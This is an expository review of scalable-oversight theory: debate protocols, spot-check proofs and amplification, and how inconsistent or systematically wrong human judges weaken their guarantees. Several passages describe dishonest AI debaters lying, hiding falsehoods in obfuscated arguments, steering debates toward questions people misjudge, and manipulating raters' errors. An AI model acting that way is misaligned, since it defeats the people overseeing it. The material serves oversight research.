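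*VariErr NLI* (2024) provides some of the best evidence for treating disagreement as noise. Four annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, for 500 pairs of sentences, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later they reviewed all the labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing whose they were. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after the researchers dropped labels that annotators had rejected as their own mistakes. It reached 0.69 when the other annotators' verdicts decided which labels stayed, but part of that increase was automatic, because dropping labels that others reject removes disagreement. The rise to 0.50 is stronger evidence because the annotators were correcting themselves. Even so, some items kept more than one label that everyone accepted as reasonable.

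The definition of an error can determine whether the variation appears to come mainly from the items or from the annotators. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted statistical models to the same 500 items under two definitions. When an error meant departing from the group's consensus, most of the variation that the model could attribute came from the items (a variance of 0.55, against 0.09 for differences between annotators and 0.05 for differences between occasions). When it meant a label that the annotator later rejected, most came from differences between annotators (1.41) and almost none from the items. There were only four annotators, so one unusually self-critical person could account for much of the second result.

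Xu and colleagues accept that misclicks and misread instructions are errors, but hold that the variety of human judgement should be preserved for its own sake, even where it does not improve a model. Making raters pick one response can also exaggerate their disagreement. In Chua, Lee and colleagues' *Hidden Consensus* (2026), 20 Malaysian participants marked responses to 107 prompts as acceptable or not. Each prompt had three responses, each judged by three people. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won majority approval. A form that required a single winner would have recorded disagreement between people who accepted the same answers. The 79% is limited evidence, though, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would have given about 80% of prompts at least two responses with majority approval. The argument for preserving differences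 therefore rests on the participants' written reasons, some of which appeal to local or cultural considerations.

These explanations call for different protocols when, for example, the judges of a debate split three to two. If the split is noise, the protocol should use more judges and combine their verdicts, and the developer should improve the instructions. If the judges apply different standards, adding judges will not resolve the disagreement, and the developer should choose a standard before the debate or report both verdicts. Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue one binding ruling but publish the dissent. If the judges have no view, they should be able to say so, and the protocol should declare no winner or ask a clearer question. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), which draws on interviews and earlier research, makes similar distinctions for labelling in general. It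 recommends retraining or replacing raters who ignore instructions, but repairing or dropping items that lack the information needed to label them.

The wrong remedy for disagreement can do damage. A majority vote hides the minority view when raters are split into two camps with firm opinions, and a model personalised to raters who have no views will fit their random answers. Dropping every question on which judges waver might remove the hard questions, which are the reason for using scalable oversight. Treating disagreement as a legitimate difference of opinion is riskiest on questions of fact. If two experts disagree about whether a program contains a security flaw, one of them is wrong, however coherent their reasons.

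Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a job of 10,000 ratings would add $250 to a cost of $5,000. This would identify raters who contradict themselves but reveal little about any particular question. Saravanan and colleagues give a rule for choosing a remedy for each question: ask again or abstain if many people have no preference, personalise if τ is high, and otherwise average out the noise. Their bound requires about 15,000 repeated pairs of answers and 61,000 single answers to guarantee the right choice for one question with 95% confidence, when both quantities are at least 0.1 from the cut-off. The bound is conservative, and their simulations used 512 single answers and at most 64 repeated pairs per question. But even PluriHarms has only 100 ratings per request, so in practice developers would have to estimate these quantities for whole classes of questions.

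## Debate proofs in which the judge's answers are random

The original case for debate rests partly on a theorem in which Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm, H. H reads the question and the debaters' statements, runs for a reasonable time (polynomial in the length of what it reads) and outputs one bit. With no debaters, H can settle only the questions it can work out itself. With one debater, it can also settle questions whose answer has a short proof that it can check. If a second debater attacks the proof, H can settle questions of the form "is there a claim x that survives every reply y?" If the number of turns can grow with the length of the question, H can settle everything in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

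Their example of counting primes shows what the judge has to do. Suppose Alice states the number of primes below 2²⁰ (about a million). H, the human judge, can test one number but not a million. Alice also gives the count for the lower half of the range, which together with the total determines the count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, so Bob points to that half and Alice splits it again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and H decides the debate by checking whether it is prime. A human who got this check wrong one time in ten would give a liar a one-in-ten chance of winning, however careful the earlier rounds had been.

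Irving and colleagues acknowledge this in their list of future work, where they describe the judges in their model as "limited but free of error". They take the theorem to suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' ability limits debate, and they leave open whether people are above that threshold. Besides a majority vote, they suggest giving better judges more weight, changing the instructions, training judges, and identifying questions that people cannot judge reliably.

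"AI safety via debate" reports one experiment with machine debaters. Its judge was fallible but perfectly consistent, an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, it recognised 59.4% of digits. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of images. The classifier's errors on random pixels were fairly scattered, but the successful lies were concentrated on a few digits, such as 4s passed off as 9s. This is partly because the rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, but it is also what one would expect if debaters look for a judge's consistent mistakes.

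The 2018 paper also left a problem with randomness unsolved. If each step of a simulation is partly random, a dishonest Alice can choose the random outcomes so that every step looks plausible but the final result is one that would almost never happen. Human answers that vary create the same problem, because Alice could assume a lenient rater at every step where leniency helps her.

### Human answers as random draws

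*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the judge access to a human oracle, which answers any question with yes or no. As *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, the 2018 model treated the human as an algorithm, whereas an oracle lets a proof count how many human judgements a debate uses. The 2023 model also requires that the honest debater can win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

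In the simplest version, the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question. Debater A writes out every step of a long piece of work, debater B identifies one step as wrong, and the verifier checks only that step. "Verifier" is the paper's word for the judge's side of the protocol, which follows fixed rules and consults people when they require it. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the work is.

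In the main version, each answer is an independent random variable. The 2024 conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* suggests interpreting this as picking a person at random and asking them. For every question z, P[O(z) = 1] is then the share of people who would say yes.

The theorem defines the right answer in terms of these shares. The debate is about a plan M, a set of instructions that include consulting people and end in yes or no. The right answer is yes if the plan would output yes more than two-thirds of the time, and no if it would output yes less than a third of the time. The theorem doesn't cover plans that fall between these thresholds. For example, if people split 60 to 40 on a question, a plan that asks one random person falls in this gap, but a plan that asks 101 random people and reports the majority doesn't, because it gives the same answer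 about 98% of the time.

### How much a plan may depend on its raters

Small errors about human opinion can build up over a long plan, so the theorem limits how sensitive the plan can be. Let O be the real human oracle and O′ any other oracle. The plan is K-Lipschitz if

$$\sup_x \left| P[M^{O}(x)=1] - P[M^{O'}(x)=1] \right| < K \, \sup_z \left| P[O(z)=1] - P[O'(z)=1] \right|$$

The left side is the largest effect that swapping the two oracles can have on the plan's output, and the right side includes the largest difference between them on any question. If K is 2 and no share changes by more than one percentage point, the chance of a final "yes" changes by less than two points.

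Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast two statistics to show why this matters. Suppose 1,000 people would all answer no, and then each has a 0.1% chance of answering yes instead. The expected share of yes answers rises by only 0.1 percentage points, but the chance that the number of yes answers is odd rises from zero to 43%. They argue that it is hardly meaningful to ask for a statistic that one wrong answer reverses.

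A checklist is a more realistic example than asking whether a count is odd, and it can be nearly as sensitive. Suppose a plan approves a contract only if raters approve each of its 100 clauses, with one rater per clause. The contract always passes if every rater is certain to approve, but only 37% of the time if each approves with probability 99%. A one-point change in each rater's probability has moved the result by 63 points, so K is at least 63. In one of the paper's extensions, A also has to devise the plan, and the verifier's side has to check that every step is clearly correct, which looks like a checklist of this kind. A plan can lower K by asking several people each question and using the majority answer, but this works poorly when opinion is almost evenly split.

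### The protocol and its guarantee

A claims that the plan would output yes at least two-thirds of the time, and B disputes this. They go through the plan one step at a time:

1. A states the probability that the answer at this step is yes, given the earlier answers that the step depends on.
2. A and B each supply a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole part.
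3. If the result is no greater than A's stated probability, the answer at this step is yes. Otherwise it is no.
4. B either accepts the step or challenges it. A challenge ends the debate.
5. After a challenge, the verifier puts the disputed question to many people. B wins if the share who say yes is too far from A's stated probability, and A wins if it is close enough.
6. If B never challenges, the answer at the last step decides the debate.

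The second step prevents either debater from controlling the random outcome alone, because the combined number is uniformly random as long as one of them picks at random. A can still lie about the probability, which the threat of a challenge is meant to deter.

By Theorem 6.2, this protocol needs on the order of K² human answers. Its completeness is 3/5, meaning that if the right answer is yes, an honest A wins at least 60% of the time whatever B does. Its soundness is 2/5, meaning that if the right answer is no and B is honest, A wins at most 40% of the time. These figures look weak mainly because the plan may give the right answer only two-thirds of the time. Each side's chance of success only needs to exceed one half, because repeating the debate and taking the majority outcome raises it (Irving, 2023, *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*). About 130 independent repeats would raise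 60% to 99%.

The paper's example is a review of whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan is to search for studies, exclude those with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exam results after at least six weeks, and analyse what remains. People judge whether a study has a clear flaw. Suppose A leaves out one study and states a probability of 3/4 that a person would see a flaw in it. If B challenges, raters look at the study. A wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 3/4, and otherwise B wins.

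The protocol uses the raters' answers to check A's forecast of human opinion, not as votes on whether to exclude the study. If 95% of raters saw the flaw, A would lose, even though the case for exclusion would be stronger than A had said. After the check, the protocol decides at random whether to exclude the study, using the forecast as the probability of exclusion, so a study in which exactly three-quarters of people see a flaw stays in the review a quarter of the time.

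### Twenty million answers for one disputed step

The paper gives exact constants. It sets d = 150K (rounded up), has the verifier collect r = 192d² log 100 answers, and lets B win if the observed share differs from A's figure by 1/(4d) or more. The smallest natural value of K is 1, which applies to a plan that asks one person one question and repeats the answer. Then d = 150, the tolerance is 1/600 (a sixth of a percentage point), and

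$$r = 192 \times 150^2 \times \ln 100 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}$$

In the caffeine example, nearly 20 million people would have to look at one study, and A would win only if between 74.83% and 75.17% of them saw the flaw. Probably fewer people than that can judge a study's methods.

Much of this number comes from choices that simplify the proof. The proof requires the verifier's estimate to fall within half the tolerance 98% of the time, and uses a simple bound on sampling error to guarantee this. By the usual normal approximation, about 1.9 million answers would give the same accuracy. The choice of 150 is also higher than necessary. With K = 1 and d = 10, the same argument still gives A at least a 54% chance of winning when the right answer is yes and at most 49% when it is no. The formula then gives about 88,000 answers, although amplifying such a narrow gap would take many more repeats.

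| What the raters have to settle | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Which side a population split 75 to 25 favours, right 99% of the time | 19 |
| The share who say yes, within 5 points, 95% of the time | Up to 385 |
| The share who say yes, within 1 point, 95% of the time | Up to 9,604 |
| One challenge with K = 1 and d lowered to 10 | About 88,000 |
| One challenge with K = 1 and the published d | About 19.9 million |
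| One challenge with K = 63 and the published d | About 79 billion |

A poll that estimates a share to within five percentage points needs a few hundred people, which a developer could afford for an occasional important question. But under the published constants, a five-point tolerance corresponds to a K of 1/30, so a poll of that size would suit only plans whose outcome hardly depends on human opinion. The checklist of 100 clauses would need more than nine answers from every person alive.

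Nobody seems to have chosen these constants for practical use. The authors also wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, mainly to learn the language. When announcing the Lean code, Irving called the paper "just a baby step". The Lean version uses different constants, which the authors advise trusting over the published ones. Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* lists other differences, such as that the Lean version measures computation only by calls to the oracle and defines the Lipschitz condition so that the theorem is slightly stronger.

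The verifier would also probably rarely have to run a poll. Suppose the right answer is yes and A states every probability accurately. B then wins up to about a third of the time by staying silent, because the plan sometimes outputs no, but at most about 2% of the time by challenging. A dishonest A has little reason to tell a large lie, because B will almost certainly challenge it and win. If both sides play well, the threat of a poll deters both large lies and baseless challenges, and no poll takes place. But debaters do not play well at the start of training, and a threat to poll 20 million people is not very credible.

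The requirement on the debaters may be harder to meet. An honest A has to know, to within about a twelfth of a percentage point, what share of people would say yes at each step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the models can simulate human judgement this accurately, concede that this may overestimate them, and ask whether an approximate version would be enough. It is hard to see where a model would learn such figures. PluriHarms has 100 ratings per request, which is enough to estimate a share only to within about ten percentage points.

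### When answers are not independent

The theorem needs every answer to be an independent draw from the same population. A real panel usually comes from one or two vendors, has read the same guidelines, and shares some habits that the wider population does not. Let ρ (rho) be the extra correlation between two panel members' answers that results. If p is the share of the population who would say yes, the variance of the observed share among n panel members is

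$$p(1-p)\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Only the second term shrinks as the panel grows. With p = 3/4 and ρ = 0.01, even an enormous panel's share will typically be about 4.3 percentage points away from the population's. That is 26 times the tolerance at K = 1, so an honest A would usually lose a challenge. At this level of precision, ρ would have to be below one in a million.

Drawing raters from the whole population removes this problem, but the population can still be wrong. If three-quarters of people would wrongly see a flaw in a sound study, the oracle's share is 3/4, and even a perfect poll would give that result. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list wrong answers on some subset of questions as an open problem.

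Asking one person repeatedly doesn't replace asking many. Suppose three-quarters of people firmly see a flaw in the study and a quarter firmly don't. One rater asked 1,000 times would give a share of 0% or 100%, and A would lose either way after truthfully saying 75%. Asking one person would be enough only if that person forgot each earlier answer and everyone was equally likely to see the flaw each time. The oracle, like the Bradley-Terry model, can't distinguish that case from one in which people firmly disagree. The conference version of the paper raises the question of whether a better model could separate inherent randomness from a judge's lack of knowledge, but it doesn't mention people who disagree because they hold different standards.

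Independence between steps also matters. Suppose half of raters think small samples are a clear flaw, half do not, and the caffeine review has 20 small studies. Any one rater would exclude all 20 or none. The protocol draws a new answer for each study, so it excludes about ten and produces a review that neither group would endorse, like the average of the three psychiatrists' scores. Choosing a standard before the debate would help here too. The protocol could ask raters whether the study has a flaw, given that small samples are acceptable.

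### Counting what the judge reads

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure the judge's workload differently, by debate query complexity. This is the smallest number of bits the judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, to decide a debate correctly. Suppose a circuit of simple logic gates can compute the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob gives the location of a wrong one. The judge reads that location, Alice's value for the gate and the values of its two inputs, and checks whether the output follows from the inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, or about 23 for a million gates.

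The main theorem extends this result to every problem that debate can efficiently decide. For an input of n bits, the judge has to read only a number of bits proportional to log n, and at least log₂(n) if the answer depends on the whole input. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, regardless of how complex the problem is. That seems a little optimistic, because 20 is the lower limit. If checking the debate took a circuit of n² gates, the upper bound would be about 43, which is still tiny compared with the input.

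The figures of 20 bits and 20 million answers overstate the difference between the two papers, because the papers count different things. Most of the 20 bits give the location of the disputed gate, which software could read. That leaves a single check, which the verifier in the 2026 paper always gets right. The paper also covers randomised verifiers, which may give the wrong verdict up to a third of the time. These verifiers choose at random which bits to read, but they read each of those bits correctly. Randomising saves almost nothing, because such a verifier must still read at least log₂(n) − 3 bits.

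Simple misreadings would not be hard to handle. If a person reading 23 bits got each one wrong with an independent probability of 1%, there would be a 21% chance of at least one mistake. Mistakes in reading the location would favour a dishonest Alice, since the verifier would probably check a gate that was correct. Reading every bit three times and taking the majority would cut the risk of any mistake to about 0.7%, but would take 69 readings. Noise takes few repetitions to remove when the question has a fixed answer. The 2023 protocol needs many queries because it has to measure the division of opinion itself very precisely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how many queries a debate would need if the verifier also had to consult a human oracle.

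## Proofs that tolerate some wrong human answers

Asking more people helps only when most of them would answer correctly. If 40% of a population would answer a question correctly, the majority answer is right 32% of the time with five raters, 25% with 11 and about 2% with 101. Researchers can't detect this problem from the votes alone, because a 60–40 split looks the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

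*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the reasons to expect shared errors of this kind. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, warn that evaluators' biases can lead to systematic errors in scalable oversight. Bowkis and colleagues expect such errors in alignment research in particular, because many of its tasks have no clear criteria for success. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) shows that even a few wrong verdicts can lead to a large error in what a model learns from debates.

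The goal of four recent theoretical works is to reach conclusions that do not depend on a few human answers, so that nobody has to know which answers are wrong.

### Letting Bob overrule some of the answers

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, models human judgement as a function H: X → ΔY, which gives each question a probability distribution over answers. As in doubly-efficient debate, a plan consults people at many points, and the debate makes it possible to skip most of the steps. A safe plan would have to ask enough people each question to average out random errors, and ask different questions to get around systematic errors (Irving's term for shared errors). Irving calls this a lot to ask, so he starts with a plan that would be safe if people made only random errors, and assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of the questions in some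 distribution μ.

The debate then gets an extra rule. Alice argues for a statement and Bob argues against it. Bob chooses a set of questions R, and whenever the debate puts one of them to people, he may replace their answer with any other. His set must be small:

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[x \in R] \le \varepsilon$$

Bob can correct exactly the answers that people get wrong if he is honest, or spoil right answers if he is dishonest. Irving concludes that, if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds even if a fraction ε of the answers are wrong. Since people may already be wrong on a fraction ε of the questions and Bob can spoil as many answers again, Alice can count on winning only if her argument would hold with wrong answers on a fraction 2ε.

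A set that covers every possible question is too large to write down. Irving therefore proposes taking a frozen copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever the debate reaches a question for people, a fresh copy of Cliff decides whether to reject the answer, and if it does, Bob supplies a new answer. Testing Cliff on random questions from μ takes no human time and shows whether it rejects too often. However, Cliff must work out in advance what to reject anywhere in the debate, which could be very hard. Irving suggests building Cliff up gradually as the debate proceeds but does not know how, because the same question may come up in different branches.

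The choice of μ is a more serious problem. Suppose people are wrong on 1% of the questions they normally receive. Skilled debaters could steer every debate to that 1%, and the judge would be wrong every time. Developers could instead collect the questions that trained debaters ask and measure errors on those. But the questions will change as the debaters learn, so an error rate measured early in training may not hold later.

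In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai asked how an experiment could measure ε when many of the questions have no known answer. Irving suggested two methods. Answers from larger teams with more expertise and time provide some check where those teams are more accurate. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. The first method misses any error the experts share. The second, which Irving concedes "isn't amazing", measures how large ε can get before progress stops, and that has no obvious connection to how often people are wrong.

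Dai's other objection got no reply in the thread. Suppose the debate is about whether one particular program halts, and μ covers all programs equally. The answers that bear on this program make up a tiny fraction of μ, so Bob can overrule all of them, and Alice can win only by proving her case without the oracle. The problem seems to lie in the assumption as much as in Bob's rule, because people who are wrong on at most 1% of all questions could still be wrong on every question about one narrow subject.

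A third participant, Roger Dearnaley, called for a richer theory of error. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or being manipulated. Tiredness mostly produces random errors, but a manipulative AI system can push errors in a direction it chooses. If so, ε depends partly on the debaters, and a test with harmless systems could underestimate it.

### Spot checks on a single prover

Debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, doubt that this is realistic. Their protocol leaves out Bob, and a single AI system (the prover) has to convince a verifier who can consult people. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no such protocol works for every plan. Roughly, if the output depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check them all.

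Chen and colleagues therefore restrict themselves to robust plans. A plan is ε-robust if changing up to a fraction ε of the answers it receives never changes its output. Here ε is a share of the questions that one plan asks, whereas Irving's is a share of a whole distribution. The simplest version of the protocol has five steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole plan and records every question and answer.
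2. The prover sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record, which makes it practically impossible to alter an entry later.
3. The prover gives a cryptographic proof that the plan, fed the recorded answers, produces the claimed output.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and puts those questions to the human oracle.
5. The verifier accepts if every answer matches the record.

If the claimed output is wrong, robustness implies that more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers are false. The chance that the spot checks miss all of them is at most

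$$(1-\varepsilon)^{2/\varepsilon} < e^{-2} \approx 13.5\%$$

When ε is 1%, the verifier needs 200 human answers, whether the plan contains ten thousand questions or ten million. About 460 answers would cut the chance of missing a lie to 1%.

These checks are meant to catch lies by the prover, and in the proof the human answers are correct by definition. But robustness also gives some protection against shared error. If people are wrong on no more than a fraction ε of the questions in the plan, the output is the same as with correct answers. Chen and colleagues consider robustness a natural requirement when people supply the answers, since a result that a few mistakes could reverse would not mean much.

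One of Chen and colleagues' own examples, checking a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct, fails the requirement. If all 100 clauses are sound, changing one answer changes the verdict, so ε must be below 1% and the verifier saves no work. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority, but that doesn't help here. With five raters per clause, the full check involves 500 answers, and changing three answers about one clause can still reverse the verdict. The verifier would need about 330 spot checks, while one person could check every clause once with 100.

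Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. They also point out that the verifier needs a description of the plan, which may not exist for tasks that people do not know how to do. Another of their protocols needs only one query, but the oracle's answers have to follow a low-degree polynomial. The verifier also has to query the oracle at points that may not correspond to any real question, so one could imagine using this protocol with a database but not with a person.

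### Probabilities for the parts of an argument

Debates that repeatedly split a question have another weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes, and Alice falsely claims that it is prime. A quick test shows both debaters that she is wrong. But suppose Alice splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none contains a factor. Bob would have to find a factor to know which interval to challenge, and nobody knows a fast way to do that with an ordinary computer.

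*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026, revised from a 2025 preprint) gives Bob an easier job. Alice splits the claim into parts, and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. Alice's reward depends on how far off Bob was, and a human answer settles the last round. In the example, Bob can say that each interval has a 10% chance of hiding a factor. Alice can't estimate these chances any better, so she can't reliably find a large error to be rewarded for.

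An honest Alice needs an argument that does not collapse under small doubts about its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if, for every δ,

$$P[\text{part } i \text{ flips}] \le \delta \text{ for every } i \quad \Longrightarrow \quad P[\text{conclusion flips}] \le \rho\,\delta$$

This has to hold however the errors in different parts are correlated. Correlation matters in the contract example. If exactly one of 100 clauses is bad and nobody knows which, each clause has only a 1% chance of being bad, but the contract is certain to fail, so its ρ is 100. The main theorem in the earlier preprint was wrong because its definition used conditional probabilities; three new co-authors found and fixed the mistake.

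With d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice who can answer every part has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1). If she answers wrongly, Bob can hold her average payoff close to zero with a moderate amount of extra computation. The second guarantee doesn't need stability, so if an argument is unstable, Alice may fail to establish something true, but she still can't profit on average from something false. One bad step invalidates a mathematical proof, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check the steps of proofs instead.

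The guarantee holds on average over questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side on a particular question. Bob's computation also grows exponentially with the number of parts. The bound contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q parts, which is about 10⁸⁹ for 99 parts.

### Checking papers at random

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes the restriction to averages. In the paper's example, an AI system claims that a modelling assumption is justified because most sound published papers support it. Alice says which papers support the assumption. Bob can then either show that Alice's argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses immediately, or choose one paper for further debate.

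Suppose Alice claims that two-thirds of the papers support the assumption. If in truth no majority does, at least a sixth of all the papers must be ones she has lied about. Bob picks at random from the two-thirds, so his chance of hitting a lie is

$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

Bob does not need to know where the lies are, so Alice gains nothing by hiding them in hard questions. But if she claims that 50 papers out of 99 support the assumption, one lie is enough to create the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50.

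Fractional block sensitivity, also written ρ, extends this reasoning to other kinds of argument. Bob gives each part i a weight tᵢ of zero or more. Every set of parts whose reversal would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest total weight that makes this possible:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every set } B \text{ that flips the conclusion}$$

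Bob then picks each part with probability tᵢ/ρ. If Alice's conclusion is false, reversing all her false parts would correct it, so those parts have a total weight of at least 1 and Bob picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. For a majority vote, the best choice is to give every supporting paper the same weight. With 99 papers this gives:

| Papers Alice says support the claim | Fewest lies if there is no majority | Bob's chance of picking a lie | ρ |
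|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

This ρ is the same quantity as in prover-estimator debate, and Li and colleagues note that ε-robustness implies a ρ of at most about 1/ε. Their condition is easier to meet in one respect, because it applies only to the argument Alice makes. A majority vote is not robust in Chen and colleagues' sense, because some question will have 49 supporting papers out of 99, and a prover could then reverse the result with one lie. In Li and colleagues' protocol, Alice would have to either claim 50 supporting papers and lose because her argument is too sensitive, or claim 66 and tell at least 17 lies.

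If the debate goes through d rounds of splitting, Bob has at least a 1/ρ^d chance of reaching a false claim that the judge can check. With three rounds, q = 99 parts per round and ρ = 4, that is 1 in 64. About 190 debates, each ending in one human answer, would catch a false claim 95% of the time. An exhaustive search would cover q^d = 99³ questions, or about 970,000. Doubly-efficient debate could also decide whether the claim is true with one human answer, but the debaters would have to do all the work of the exhaustive search. Under the new protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does.

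Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it can only put questions to the human oracle and see the answers. Whatever questions a checker tends to ask, it will rarely look at some set of answers that would change the conclusion. Being right with probability 1 − δ takes at least (1 − 2δ)ρ^d queries, or 58 in the example for 95% reliability. This bound counts Bob's queries as well as the judge's and assumes that all the final questions are different. To do better, a protocol would have to assume something about how human answers relate to each other. Classical proof techniques would require something like the source code of human judgement. Li and colleagues think this is implausible, but they hope that a weaker assumption might be enough.

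### Raters who disagree on a quarter of items

Of the four models, only Irving's allows raters' answers to vary, and it does not include the number of people to ask. The other three proofs treat human judgement as a fixed yes-or-no function. This is a large simplification, because raters in preference datasets typically disagree on 20% to 30% of items.

The protocols can also reject honest provers, because one mismatch with a human answer is enough to reject a claim in both Chen and colleagues' spot checks and a series of 190 debates that stops at the first loss. Suppose raters agree 73% of the time because each is right 84% of the time on every item. An honest prover would then pass 200 checks by single raters less than once in a quadrillion attempts. With a majority vote of 19 raters on each question, the prover would pass about 95% of the time. That takes 3,800 human answers, which is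 feasible for an important question. Because only the majority's answer matters, this is far fewer than the 20 million answers that doubly-efficient debate could require for one disputed step.

This fix fails if the 73% arises because raters are certain on 46% of items and answer the rest at random. No panel, however large, would give a stable answer on the other 54%. The plan would need to produce the same output regardless of the answers to more than half of its questions, which takes far more tolerance than handling a few flipped answers. The fix also fails if raters split evenly because they apply different standards, unless the developer chooses a standard first. Developers also cannot estimate ε from the agreement rate, because agreement does not measure accuracy.

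Worst-case tolerance also doesn't account for the direction of mistakes, which can matter more than their number. Suppose 66 of the 99 papers support the assumption, and one rater judges each paper with an independent 16% chance of error. The raters will misjudge about 16 papers on average, but most of these errors cancel, and the majority is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. If the raters instead share a prejudice that makes them reject 17 of the supporting papers, the majority is wrong every time.

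In a debate with several rounds, shared errors can grow with each round. If humans answer each final question wrongly with probability δ, ρ-stability limits the chance of a wrong conclusion after d rounds to ρ^d × δ, and the worst correlated pattern of errors can reach that limit. With a ρ of 4 and three rounds, a 1% error rate on the final questions could make the conclusion wrong 64% of the time. Guaranteeing a correct conclusion 95% of the time would require an error rate below 0.08%.

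## Splitting a question when the judge of each part can err

Decomposition is supposed to make judging easier, because each part is smaller than the whole. It also requires more judgements, and any of them can be wrong. Two proposals from 2018, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, depend on people's judgement of the parts, but neither paper measured how good that judgement is.

In iterated amplification, a person splits up a question and combines an AI system's answers to the parts. Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. AI systems would estimate costs, delays and likely use, and a person would weigh these against each other and decide which risks are acceptable. Two people could accept every estimate and still choose different designs.

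The algorithm that took the person's place in the paper's experiments always got correct answers to the simplest questions. Accuracy still fell slightly with each level of splitting, because a correct answer needs several correct answers from the level below. The algorithm for finding the shortest path through a network had some protection against mistakes, because it collected two candidates for the next step and dropped any that was not connected to the starting point. This worked because the algorithm could check a connection without error. A person comparing two cost estimates cannot do that. In a post for OpenAI, Christiano and Amodei wrote that later versions would probably include feedback from people.

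Recursive reward modelling needs human judgement at every level. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes a user who trains one AI system by giving feedback on its work, then uses that system to help evaluate a second one on a harder task, and repeats the process for still harder tasks. To train a system that writes fantasy novels, the user would rely on assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose. The user would have trained those assistants with the same kind of feedback, so inconsistent judgements of plot summaries would carry over into the judgement of novels.

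Leike and colleagues expect the user to do a smaller share of the evaluation at each level, which gives each remaining judgement more influence. They call it an important open question whether errors accumulate, and suggest that groups of AI systems, or systems trained to look for mistakes, might reduce these errors. The paper considers only a single user, which rules out disagreement between raters, but that user could still answer differently on different days.

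### Five parts at 84% accuracy

Suppose each judgement is right 84% of the time, which is what 73% agreement would imply if every item were equally hard, and that errors are independent. If a question has five parts and the judges must get all of them right, the chance of a correct answer is

$$0.84^5 \approx 42\%$$

If the five judgements are instead about the same fact and the majority decides, the chance is

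$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.84^k \; 0.16^{5-k} \approx 97\%$$

The judges are equally good in both cases. The rule for combining their answers also determines how often two separate panels would reach the same verdict:

| Rule | Verdict is right | Two panels agree |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement | 84% | 73% |
| Every part must pass, and all five are sound | 42% | 51% |
| Every part must pass, and one of the five is flawed | 92% | 85% |
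| Majority of five judgements of one fact | 97% | 94% |

When every part must pass, most mistakes are rejections of good work. Work with one flaw gets through only if the judge of the flawed part misses the flaw and the other four judges pass their parts, which happens 8% of the time (0.16 × 0.84⁴). Rejecting more good work in order to let through less flawed work may be reasonable for a safety check, but in training it would mean withholding the reward from good work more than half the time.

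Errors also build up across levels. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of a system that misbehaves 1% of the time. If a process combines ten of its decisions and any single failure ruins the result, the process fails 9.6% of the time. If human judgements are 84% accurate and every answer needs two correct answers from the level below, accuracy falls to 71% after one level, 50% after two and 25% after three. In iterated amplification, training might correct some of these errors, because a model that learns from many noisy answers to similar questions tends to reproduce the most common one. It would also reproduce any mistake that most people make.

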